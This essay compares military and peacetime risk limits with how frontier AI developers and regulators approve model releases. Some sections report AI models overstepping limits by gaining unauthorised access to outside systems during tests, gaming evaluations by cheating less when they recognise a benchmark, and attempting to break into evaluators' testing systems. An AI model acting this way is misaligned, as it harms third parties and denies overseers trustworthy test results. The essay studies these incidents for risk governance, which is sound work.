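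| Duration | Usually seconds or minutes | Months or years |
| Size of harm | Usually limited by the weapon and the number of people nearby | Rare outcomes may be far larger than typical ones |
| Correction | None after impact | Possible for a hosted model, but not for downloaded copies |

An attacker whose request a model refuses can rephrase it, split it into harmless-looking parts or switch to another model, whereas a bomb can't adapt when a wall absorbs its blast. The attacker's chance of success therefore depends on what the developer does, and it can change after release as users share methods. A test in the week before release covers only the methods the testers thought of.

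Rare outcomes are the hardest to estimate. Suppose one pathway to harm kills 20 people in a typical year and another has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a million. The second adds 100 expected deaths a year, five times as many as the first. But it would add 1,000 if the true probability were one in 1,000, and only ten if the probability were one in 100,000. Ten years without a disaster would be unsurprising at any of these probabilities, so experience would not soon show which was right.

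The malfunctions that the military method leaves out can make a casualty estimate too low, but the weapon limits the size of the error. An estimate for an AI release that left out unlikely events could omit most of the expected harm.

An air force that strikes thousands of targets could compare its predictions with the results, though the Pentagon appears not to have done so. A developer has far fewer cases to check, because it releases only a few major models a year, each different from the last. It could still test its predictions for common harms. If it predicted that a model would increase phishing losses by 10 percent, it could look at reported losses a year later, but it would struggle to separate its model's effect from that of its competitors' models.

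Unlike a bomber crew, a developer that hosts the model on its own computers can watch for misuse after release and tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. A good estimate would include the harm likely to occur before anyone notices a problem, which depends on how closely the developer is watching.

A developer may be monitoring its models' use less closely than it believes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on chats with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are probably less dangerous than the general public, so the added risk may have been small. But if a harm estimate made during those eleven months assumed that the filters ran on all chats, that assumption was false.

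### An outside check on Anthropic's August report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has carried out the most detailed published check of a developer's estimates. It examined how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faster research could harm outsiders indirectly, because it leaves less time to understand each model and prepare safeguards before a more capable one arrives. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress.

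In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

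METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any such estimate, so the estimate could not reliably show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Readers need to see the estimate and its range, as they do with the military label "low".

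METR also produced its own figures for October, estimating that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that an index of test scores was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

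METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, and METR accepted no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. The Pentagon does not appear to have allowed a comparable outside check of its casualty estimates. But Anthropic redacted from the assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A Korean summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power, and that METR thought readers had to rely on METR's judgement more than was desirable.

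METR had disagreed with Anthropic on the subject before this review. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on the February report, warned that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey Anthropic had used. It also argued that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating it completely, a possibility missing from the February argument.

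### Real systems in supposedly closed tests

Incidents during testing give developers some evidence about what a model may do on its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

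Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed other tests with internet access, and Anthropic discovered the gap only while gathering records to share with METR, which led to the fourth case. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The first count was therefore too low, much as military reviewers undercount civilian harm when their log of strikes is incomplete.

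A separate incident happened in AISI's own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 attempts at a hacking challenge, and these actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards in Anthropic's general releases were off.

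Nine of 43 attempts is about 21 percent, but with so few attempts, the true rate for that challenge could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. Three cases in 141,000 records is about one in 47,000. The two counts cover different models, tasks and kinds of harm. Neither gives the chance of harm when an ordinary customer uses the model, because both come from hacking tests without the usual safeguards. A developer that used either number in the risk chain could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

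The models in these incidents said they believed they were in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this excuses their behaviour by recreating AISI's challenge in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

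### Models that recognise tests

A test is a poor guide to later harm if a model behaves differently when it recognises the test. Testers can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes as it works. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Testers may know that a model has recognised a test without knowing how this changed its behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for leaving this unclear. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during audits and found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of them. But the company published little about whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise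 have made. Without that information, nobody knows in which direction to adjust the results, or by how much.

A small experiment suggests that the adjustment could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the related model Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. A developer that tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would underestimate the cheating nearly fivefold. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

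Cheating can also distort capability scores. A model that finds the answer file instead of solving the problem looks more capable than it is. AISI built a monitor to detect such attempts and treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some. In one case, a setup mistake had made a hacking test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

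Developers could reduce these errors by running the same task with and without signs that it is a test, having people read a sample of the records, and comparing test results with behaviour after release. They could then give a range for the chance of a harmful action, as Murray and colleagues did for each factor in an attack. The range might be very wide, but whoever approves the release would at least see how much of the estimate is guesswork.

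## Peacetime limits on risk to the public

American troops training with live ammunition follow their own service's range regulations rather than the military's method for estimating casualties. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that method is for wartime targeting and accepts "a greater level of risk than acceptable for training". A crew must therefore protect bystanders more strictly in training than when firing the same shell in combat.

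An AI release is more like a military exercise than a wartime strike. Developers release models in peacetime, and the people exposed do not live beside an enemy's ammunition store. Exercises usually differ from war in two ways: there is no enemy, and the people at risk are the force's own public. An AI release matches the second only partly, because it also exposes people in other countries. A developer might also argue that holding back would help a hostile rival, which would make some of the wartime reasoning relevant again. But the developer would then have to explain why the stricter peacetime standard should not apply.

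### Test ranges and rocket launches

The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) gives the limits that American test ranges use for missiles, rockets, artillery and space launches. The document is advisory, and each range writes its own rules from it. A casualty here means a serious injury or a death. On any one mission:

- No member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty.
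- The expected number of casualties among the whole public may not exceed 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

People essential to the mission have accepted some risk by taking the job, so their individual limit is ten times the public's and their collective limit is three times the public's. The council also recommends an annual limit of 0.003 expected public casualties, which 30 missions at the full per-mission limit would reach.

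The federal regulations in the eCFR's continuously updated *Safety criteria* allow a private launch company to start a flight only if the risks to the public are within the same two limits.

Wartime practice allows far more risk than these limits. With a cut-off value of 5, a local commander could approve a strike with a casualty estimate of 5, which carries as much expected harm as 50,000 launches at the full collective limit. For individuals, a "low" result at level 1 allows almost a 10 percent chance of a serious wound, about 100,000 times the launch limit. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because the 10 percent applies to someone at the edge of the hazard area when the weapon explodes as planned, while the launch figure includes the chance that nothing goes wrong.

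The council bases its limits on the principle that the public should face no more risk than from comparable activities that people do not choose, but the exact number for the collective limit came at least partly from existing practice. NASA (2021) recounts that the ranges used to allow 30 expected casualties per million missions for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and distant blast waves). Commanders were regularly accepting a combined risk of 90 to 100 per million, so in 2010 the council adopted a single limit of 100 per million and let them divide it among the hazards. The FAA (2016), the American aviation regulator, then applied the combined limit to commercial launches, citing the government's greater experience and the standards of other agencies.

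Launch companies now want higher limits. In its *Recommendation Report* (2026), the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, an FAA advisory committee with industry and government members, asked the agency to consider raising them. It argued that the limits were more than 15 years old and made inland launch sites hard to use. It also objected that companies now had to count risks to distant ships under the same limit. The FAA had suggested letting the limit for each mission rise with the rocket's capability, alongside an annual risk budget for the whole industry, but the members could not agree on an approach. The regulations still contained the old limits in August 2026. The committee's request and reasons are public, whereas armed forces have changed their wartime limits largely out of public view.

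### Reactors, aircraft and British industry

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets its reactor safety goals relative to risks that people already face. The first goal is that an average person near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents no greater than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. The second limits the risk of fatal cancer from the plant to 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. If other accidents kill 50 in every 100,000 people a year, the first goal allows a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million.

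These goals were never regulations, but they influenced later ones. Plant operators also work to a limit on the probability of an earlier event, damage to the reactor core. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the American limit as 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year and the French limit as ten times stricter. Core damage often harms nobody outside the plant, but engineers can estimate its likelihood more easily than the number of deaths. AI developers use capability thresholds for much the same reason.

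The online compilation *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* cites American aircraft certification guidance under which the chance of a catastrophic failure must be below 1 in a billion per flight hour. Such a failure would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. A fleet that flies 10 million hours a year could have up to a 1 in 100 chance each year of any particular failure of this kind. Passengers have chosen to fly, so this limit mainly protects customers rather than third parties.

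Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets two boundaries for risk. According to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a risk above the upper boundary is unacceptable, and one below the lower boundary is broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the company must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. For a member of the public, the upper boundary is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year and the lower is 1 in a million.

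HSE developed this scheme for nuclear power and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The numbers may vary because people accept some hazards more readily than others, as HSE noted in its guidance on nuclear risk. Like the duty to take precautions in war, ALARP stops a company from treating the upper limit as an allowance. American test ranges have a similar rule.

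| Activity | Who or what is at risk | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US test ranges and commercial launches | Any one member of the public | 1 in a million chance of a casualty per mission |
| US test ranges and commercial launches | The whole public | 0.0001 expected casualties per mission |
| US nuclear plants | Average person nearby | 0.1 percent of the risk of death from other accidents |
| US nuclear plants | Reactor core | 1 in 10,000 chance of damage per reactor per year |
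| Large aircraft | Aircraft and people aboard | Below 1 in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure |
| British industry | Any one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year |

Because the American limit applies to each launch rather than each year, a company that launched 100 rockets a year past the same house could meet it every time and still expose the resident to a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the most that Britain tolerates. An AI limit per release would have the same weakness if developers released many models, or updated one model every week without counting the updates as releases.

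### Individual and collective risk

The launch regulations need both an individual limit and a collective limit. Without the individual limit, a company could put nearly all the risk on one family living beside the launch pad. Without the collective limit, it could fly over a city as long as the risk to each resident was small.

The individual and collective limits are equally strict when 100 people are exposed. If each of them faces a 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty, the expected number of casualties is 0.0001, which is the collective limit. When more people are exposed, the collective limit is stricter. For a town of 50,000 people under the flight path, it caps the average risk per person at 1 in 500 million.

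A widely used AI model exposes far more than 100 people, so a collective limit would nearly always determine whether it was allowed. But a fixed collective limit is hard to apply to a product used worldwide. An expected 0.0001 casualties spread over 8 billion people is an average risk of 1 in 80 trillion each, and no car, medicine or power grid could meet that. The FAA's idea of raising the limit with a rocket's capability would ease this problem for ordinary harms, because a more useful activity could carry more total risk. It would also give developers a reason to exaggerate how useful their models are, just as a sliding scale gives militaries a reason to exaggerate the value of their targets.

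### Extra weight for large accidents

A collective limit implies a limit on the probability of a single event. If one accident would use up the whole allowance, its probability can be at most 0.0001 divided by the number of casualties it would cause. An accident with 1,000 casualties can have at most a 1 in 10 million chance per launch.

This conversion treats one accident with 1,000 casualties as exactly as bad as 1,000 accidents with one casualty each. The test ranges go further. The formula in the Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2020) is:

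**chance of N or more casualties ≤ 0.0001 ÷ N^1.5**

For 1,000 casualties, the formula gives about 1 in 316 million, which is about 32 times stricter than the simple conversion. The formula was provisional in 2020. The Range Commanders Council has since dropped that label and moved the formula to a supplement. Ranges may instead follow the FAA's separate rule on large accidents.

The extra weight can favour a mission with more expected harm. Suppose one flight path has a 1 in 100 million chance of injuring 1,000 people, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring one. The first path has a tenth of the second's expected casualties, but it fails the formula and the second passes. A person killed in an accident loses just as much whether or not others die too, so regulators need a reason to accept this result.

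Regulators have some reasons to limit the risk of large accidents more strictly. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* mentions the public reaction to a major disaster as a reason society may want stricter control. The test ranges count severe damage to their own future operations as a catastrophe, and a single large accident could close a range. Large accidents can also overwhelm the hospitals and rescuers who would have saved some of the victims. That last reason gets stronger as the disaster grows, because fewer people outside it are left to help with recovery, and human extinction would leave none.

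### Applying launch limits to human extinction

Some people worry that a future AI system could kill everyone. The table shows the highest chance of such an event, and of an accident with 1,000 casualties, that each launch limit would permit.

| Limit per launch | 1,000 casualties | All 8 billion people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Individual | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Collective | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 80 trillion |
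| Collective, with extra weight for large accidents | 1 in 316 million | about 1 in 7 quintillion |

The individual limit is the same for any population size because it concerns one person's risk. If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk is the probability of the event. The collective limit counts every death, so the permitted probability shrinks as the population grows. For 8 billion people, the two limits differ by a factor of 80 million. The last row applies the formula far beyond its intended use, since the council's chart stops at 1,000 casualties.

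The individual limit is too weak for risks of human extinction. A 1 in a million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths per release, as many as from 80 million launches at the collective limit. The British upper boundary would be weaker still, because a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1 percent over a century. British regulators would also require every practicable reduction in risk, but they set the boundary for people living near factories, where most of the country would survive any accident.

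The collective limit has the opposite fault. No test or calculation could distinguish a 1 in 80 trillion chance of extinction from a 1 in a billion chance, so enforcing the limit would in practice ban any system with a believable route to extinction. People who want such a ban should argue for it directly, as the drafters of Additional Protocol I did when they largely prohibited attacks on dams, rather than present it as the result of a rule for rocket debris.

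The individual limit is still useful as a minimum test. If a release carried more than a 1 in a million chance of extinction, the developer would impose a greater risk on every person alive than a launch company may impose on its nearest neighbour. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* makes a similar criticism: many people are comfortable with chances of extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives.

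### Who may accept the remaining risk

Peacetime limits allow exceptions, but only with approval. A range commander may accept a risk above the criteria if the mission and the national need warrant it. The commander must understand the extra risk and the benefit and record the decision in a formal waiver, preferably before the mission. The Range Commanders Council wants the commander's briefing to cover the main assumptions, the possible catastrophic losses, and the size and effect of the uncertainties. The casualty worksheet for a strike gives a commander much less information. A private launch company must get its waiver from the FAA.

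The Pentagon's standard for designing safe equipment, MIL-STD-882E, links each level of risk to the official who must accept it. Engineers first rate how severe an accident would be, from negligible to catastrophic, and how likely it is, from improbable to frequent. A grid then combines the two ratings into one of four risk levels. Under the department's acquisition policy, these officials may accept them:

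| Risk level | Example | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| High | A fatal accident that is likely to happen sometime in an item's life | The armed service's senior acquisition executive |
| Serious | A fatal accident that is unlikely but possible | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Medium | A fatal accident so unlikely that it may never happen | The programme manager |
| Low | A minor injury that is unlikely | The programme manager |

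Wartime cut-off values depend only on a casualty estimate. This grid also uses probability, so it can rate an accident that will probably never happen. But it would work badly for very large disasters, because its most severe category begins at a single death. An "improbable" accident gets a medium rating whether it would kill one mechanic or a whole city, and a programme manager could accept either risk. A version for AI would need several categories above one death, with more senior people responsible for the more severe ones.

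A representative of the equipment's future users must also agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. The standard gives no such role to people who live near the base. The users are soldiers who will handle the equipment, so their consent matters, but an AI developer that copied this rule would consult its customers and leave out third parties.

The more basic difference is who sets the limit. Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, aviation, food and drug industries, governments commonly define the acceptable risk and companies must show that their products stay within it. They found that AI developers mostly govern themselves.

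### Limits without failure data

One objection is that the older limits rest on evidence AI developers do not have. Engineers can test how metal cracks and how far debris flies, and they can study past crashes. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Developers might therefore respond to a numerical limit with invented numbers, and *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* warns against rules that lead companies to offer "fake low probabilities" supported by clever experiments.

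The objection is right about AI but overstates how precisely launch risk can be estimated. The Range Commanders Council acknowledges that the range of plausible values for a launch's risk can span several orders of magnitude. A range must therefore calculate the uncertainty unless its estimate is below a third of the collective limit. That safety margin looks thin, since if an estimate at a third of the limit were 100 times too low, the true risk would be 33 times the limit. The council relies on its methods usually overstating the risk. A developer could not assume the same about estimates of AI misuse.

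Launch companies also lack enough flights to prove their rockets reliable. One way to meet the FAA's rule on large accidents is to demonstrate reliability comparable to that of civil aircraft, but this would take about 87,000 flights without a failure. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee noted that the FAA had licensed just over 900 launches and 54 re-entries, and called this record statistically insignificant.

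The FAA therefore allows companies to limit the consequences of a failure without estimating how likely it is. Under the eCFR text, a company may rely on a system that ends the flight safely, for example by destroying the rocket over the sea. Or it may show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. An AI developer could likewise estimate the damage a model could do with the access it has, and restrict that access, even if it has no idea how likely the model is to act against its instructions. This works only while the developer can still intervene, which it cannot do with downloaded copies.

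Launch companies have found the rule hard to meet for vehicles returning from orbit. These vehicles often have to fly over populated land, and blowing one up would only scatter the debris. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee wants a blanket waiver for them, and a new rule that would only require the risk of a large accident to be "extremely remote". That wording could apply to more kinds of vehicle, but it is as vague as Anthropic's "very unlikely".

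MIL-STD-882E recognises that past failures are a poor guide to how often new software will fail. Engineers therefore rate software by how much control it has over dangerous equipment and how severe an accident could be. The more control it has and the worse the possible accident, the more thorough the design work and testing must be. This method would transfer to AI more easily than a failure rate would, although thorough testing does not help much if a model can distinguish tests from real use.

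Regulators have also set limits before they knew how to use them. The NRC proposed its safety goals in 1982, began a two-year evaluation in 1983 and adopted the final policy in 1986. In Britain, officials meant the three categories of risk to cover all risks "whether or not they are quantifiable", according to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*. Regulators who wait for good data may not act until after an accident. Behrens and Özcan point out that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the Teton Dam collapse of 1976.

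These examples show that a government can choose a limit early, but not that anyone can prove a developer has met it. Suppose plausible estimates of a risk run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, and the limit is 1 in a million. Whether the release goes ahead then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the risk is below the limit, it has to wait or add safeguards, but if a regulator must show that the risk is above the limit, the release proceeds. Launch companies have to show that they meet their limits, and there is no obvious reason to treat a developer with weaker evidence more leniently.

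The eCFR text also requires launch companies to compare data from each flight with the assumptions in their safety analysis and resolve any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again. AI developers could do the same for common harms, but there would be no data to review for extinction, so the limit on that risk would have to be strict enough to work without later correction.

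## Who approves an AI release, and at what level of risk

The decision to release a risky AI model rests mostly with the developer's own chief executive, whereas a launch company needs the FAA's permission to exceed the public risk limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published frontier safety frameworks. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe who reviews a model and what triggers the review, but none sets a maximum probability for a given amount of harm.

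### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the most detail. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December.

Anthropic reviews its risks mainly on a regular schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and some internal ones, whether or not a release is due. A new model needs its own published risk analysis if Anthropic judges it significantly more capable than every model already covered by one.

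Specialists inside the company draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. The Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, normally hear about the decision afterwards.

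The Board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only if marginal risk played a major role in the decision. That happens when Anthropic accepts that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but argues that its models add little to it because rivals' models pose similar dangers.

Whether the decision goes to a higher level therefore depends on the kind of argument made for release, rather than the amount of expected harm. If the two executives rate the risk as low, they can approve the release alone. If they rate it as high but no worse than the risk from what rivals are doing, they must go to the Board and the Trust. A low rating lets them skip that step, much as a commander whose estimate is just under the cut-off value doesn't have to call headquarters. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, presumably including whether marginal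 risk played a "major" role.

Anthropic must arrange a full outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the company's threshold for automated AI research, and is so heavily redacted that public readers cannot judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the Board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days. By then the executives have already decided. Anthropic hopes to move the outside review to before the Board and the Trust see the report, but has not committed to doing so. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.

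### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties review to what a model can do. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets a "high" and a "critical" capability threshold for each. A model that reaches the high threshold must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the critical threshold must also have them during development.

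A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff examines the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. A committee of the Board oversees the process, and the Board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI used the critical threshold in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests. The public was using Astra by the autumn, so the finding did not permanently bar the release.

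*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI did not specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work. Two reviewers could therefore follow the framework and reach opposite decisions. If testers are 95 percent confident that a safeguard will hold, a reviewer who requires 90 percent confidence would approve the release, and one who requires 99 percent would refuse it.

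Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also relies on capability thresholds. Under the previous version, an internal governance body had to accept the company's safety argument before release. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a governance section. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the section thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

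### Numbers without a limit

OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This sets the size of the harm but not its probability. A 1 in 100 chance of killing 5,000 people means 50 expected deaths, while a 1 in 10 million chance means 0.0005. Both are risks of severe harm, so the definition is no basis for accepting one and refusing the other.

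Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without attaching a number to it. It recommends that the whole industry require a "strong argument" that attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Whoever judges the argument decides how large an increase is significant.

Its most precise threshold, for automated AI research, is the doubled rate of progress that METR examined. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective computing power grows ninefold. A year at double speed would contain two normal years of progress, so the multiplier would be 9 × 9 = 81. The threshold measures how little time there may be to prepare for the next model, not how many people that model might hurt.

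### The threshold Anthropic met

In a share prospectus filed in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had done so. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes the company's explanation, which is based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on anything observed in current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies when Anthropic either observes or expects the doubling.

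Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document that accompanies the model, is dated the day before. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

But they could lead to different procedures. The duty to arrange an outside review depends on whether a particular model is "highly capable", which Anthropic defines as crossing the same threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed it but its newest model has not, the policy is unclear about whether the duty applies.

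Meeting the threshold also triggers other measures. For example, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security problems and suspicious behaviour. None of this requires anyone to refuse a release. Anthropic commits to delay only in certain cases, which depend on what its competitors are doing.

### When competitors go ahead

Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy required the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

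Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic won't promise to follow those recommendations alone.

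It still commits to delaying development and release in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

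Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless competitor. In that situation, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. Both commitments also depend on evidence about other companies' unreleased models, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

OpenAI reserves a similar freedom. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the company might change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

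The last condition stops OpenAI from undercutting a competitor, but it still lets the least careful developer determine how far everyone else may relax.

### The law in Europe and the United States

Public rules now cover these companies too, and they differ in whether an official can keep a model off the market.

| Rule | What the developer does | Can an official stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Sets criteria for acceptable risk, applies them and reports to the EU's AI Office | No routine approval beforehand, but the European Commission can demand that a model be restricted or withdrawn |
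| California's SB 53 | Publishes and follows a safety framework, reports on new models and serious incidents | No, but the state can seek civil penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | No, but the state can seek civil penalties |
| White House Accord (2026) | Promises internal controls, audits and board oversight | No, the accord is voluntary |

The European code comes closest to addressing how much risk is acceptable. It is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must explain how it will decide whether a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models, is acceptable. It must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and leave a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not proceed.

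The company writes the criteria itself, however, so a lenient developer and a strict one could each follow their own tiers and reach different decisions about the same model. The AI Office receives their reports and can question the reasoning. Under the Act, the Commission can also demand that a company reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a company that refuses. But a company does not need the Commission's agreement before it releases a model.

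California defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Like OpenAI's definition, this sets a minimum size for the harm but no maximum probability. A developer can release a model that poses a large risk and still comply with the law if it discloses the risk truthfully and follows its own framework.

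The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Negotiations with the governor removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. "Unreasonable" is as vague as "excessive" in the proportionality rule, but the ban would have let a court decide that a company had accepted too much risk. As it stands, the act mostly lets the state check whether the company published the required documents and followed them.

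GovAI notes that the Californian, New York and European rules built on the companies' frameworks. This made the rules practical, since companies already knew how to follow them. It also meant that legislators kept the arrangement in which each developer chooses its own limit.

The federal government has preferred making agreements with companies to regulating them. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The signatories accepted four layers of oversight, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

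In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Even without a law on releases, a government may be able to stop a model. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026), a post on a personal blog, mentions that the US government pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. It does not give the legal basis. If the account is right, officials had the power to intervene but no published standard for when to use it.

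### Military and company escalation compared

The American system of cut-off values, as it stood before the Pentagon dropped them in 2018, gives four points of comparison.

| | US strikes with a cut-off value | Frontier AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| Does a number send the decision upwards? | Yes, the casualty estimate | No, mainly capability levels and judgement |
| Does the decision leave the unit that gains from approval? | Yes, but it stays within the government fighting the war | Usually not, since the company's executives decide |
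| Does a particular person answer for it? | Yes, the approving commander or official | Yes at Anthropic and OpenAI, less clearly at Google DeepMind |
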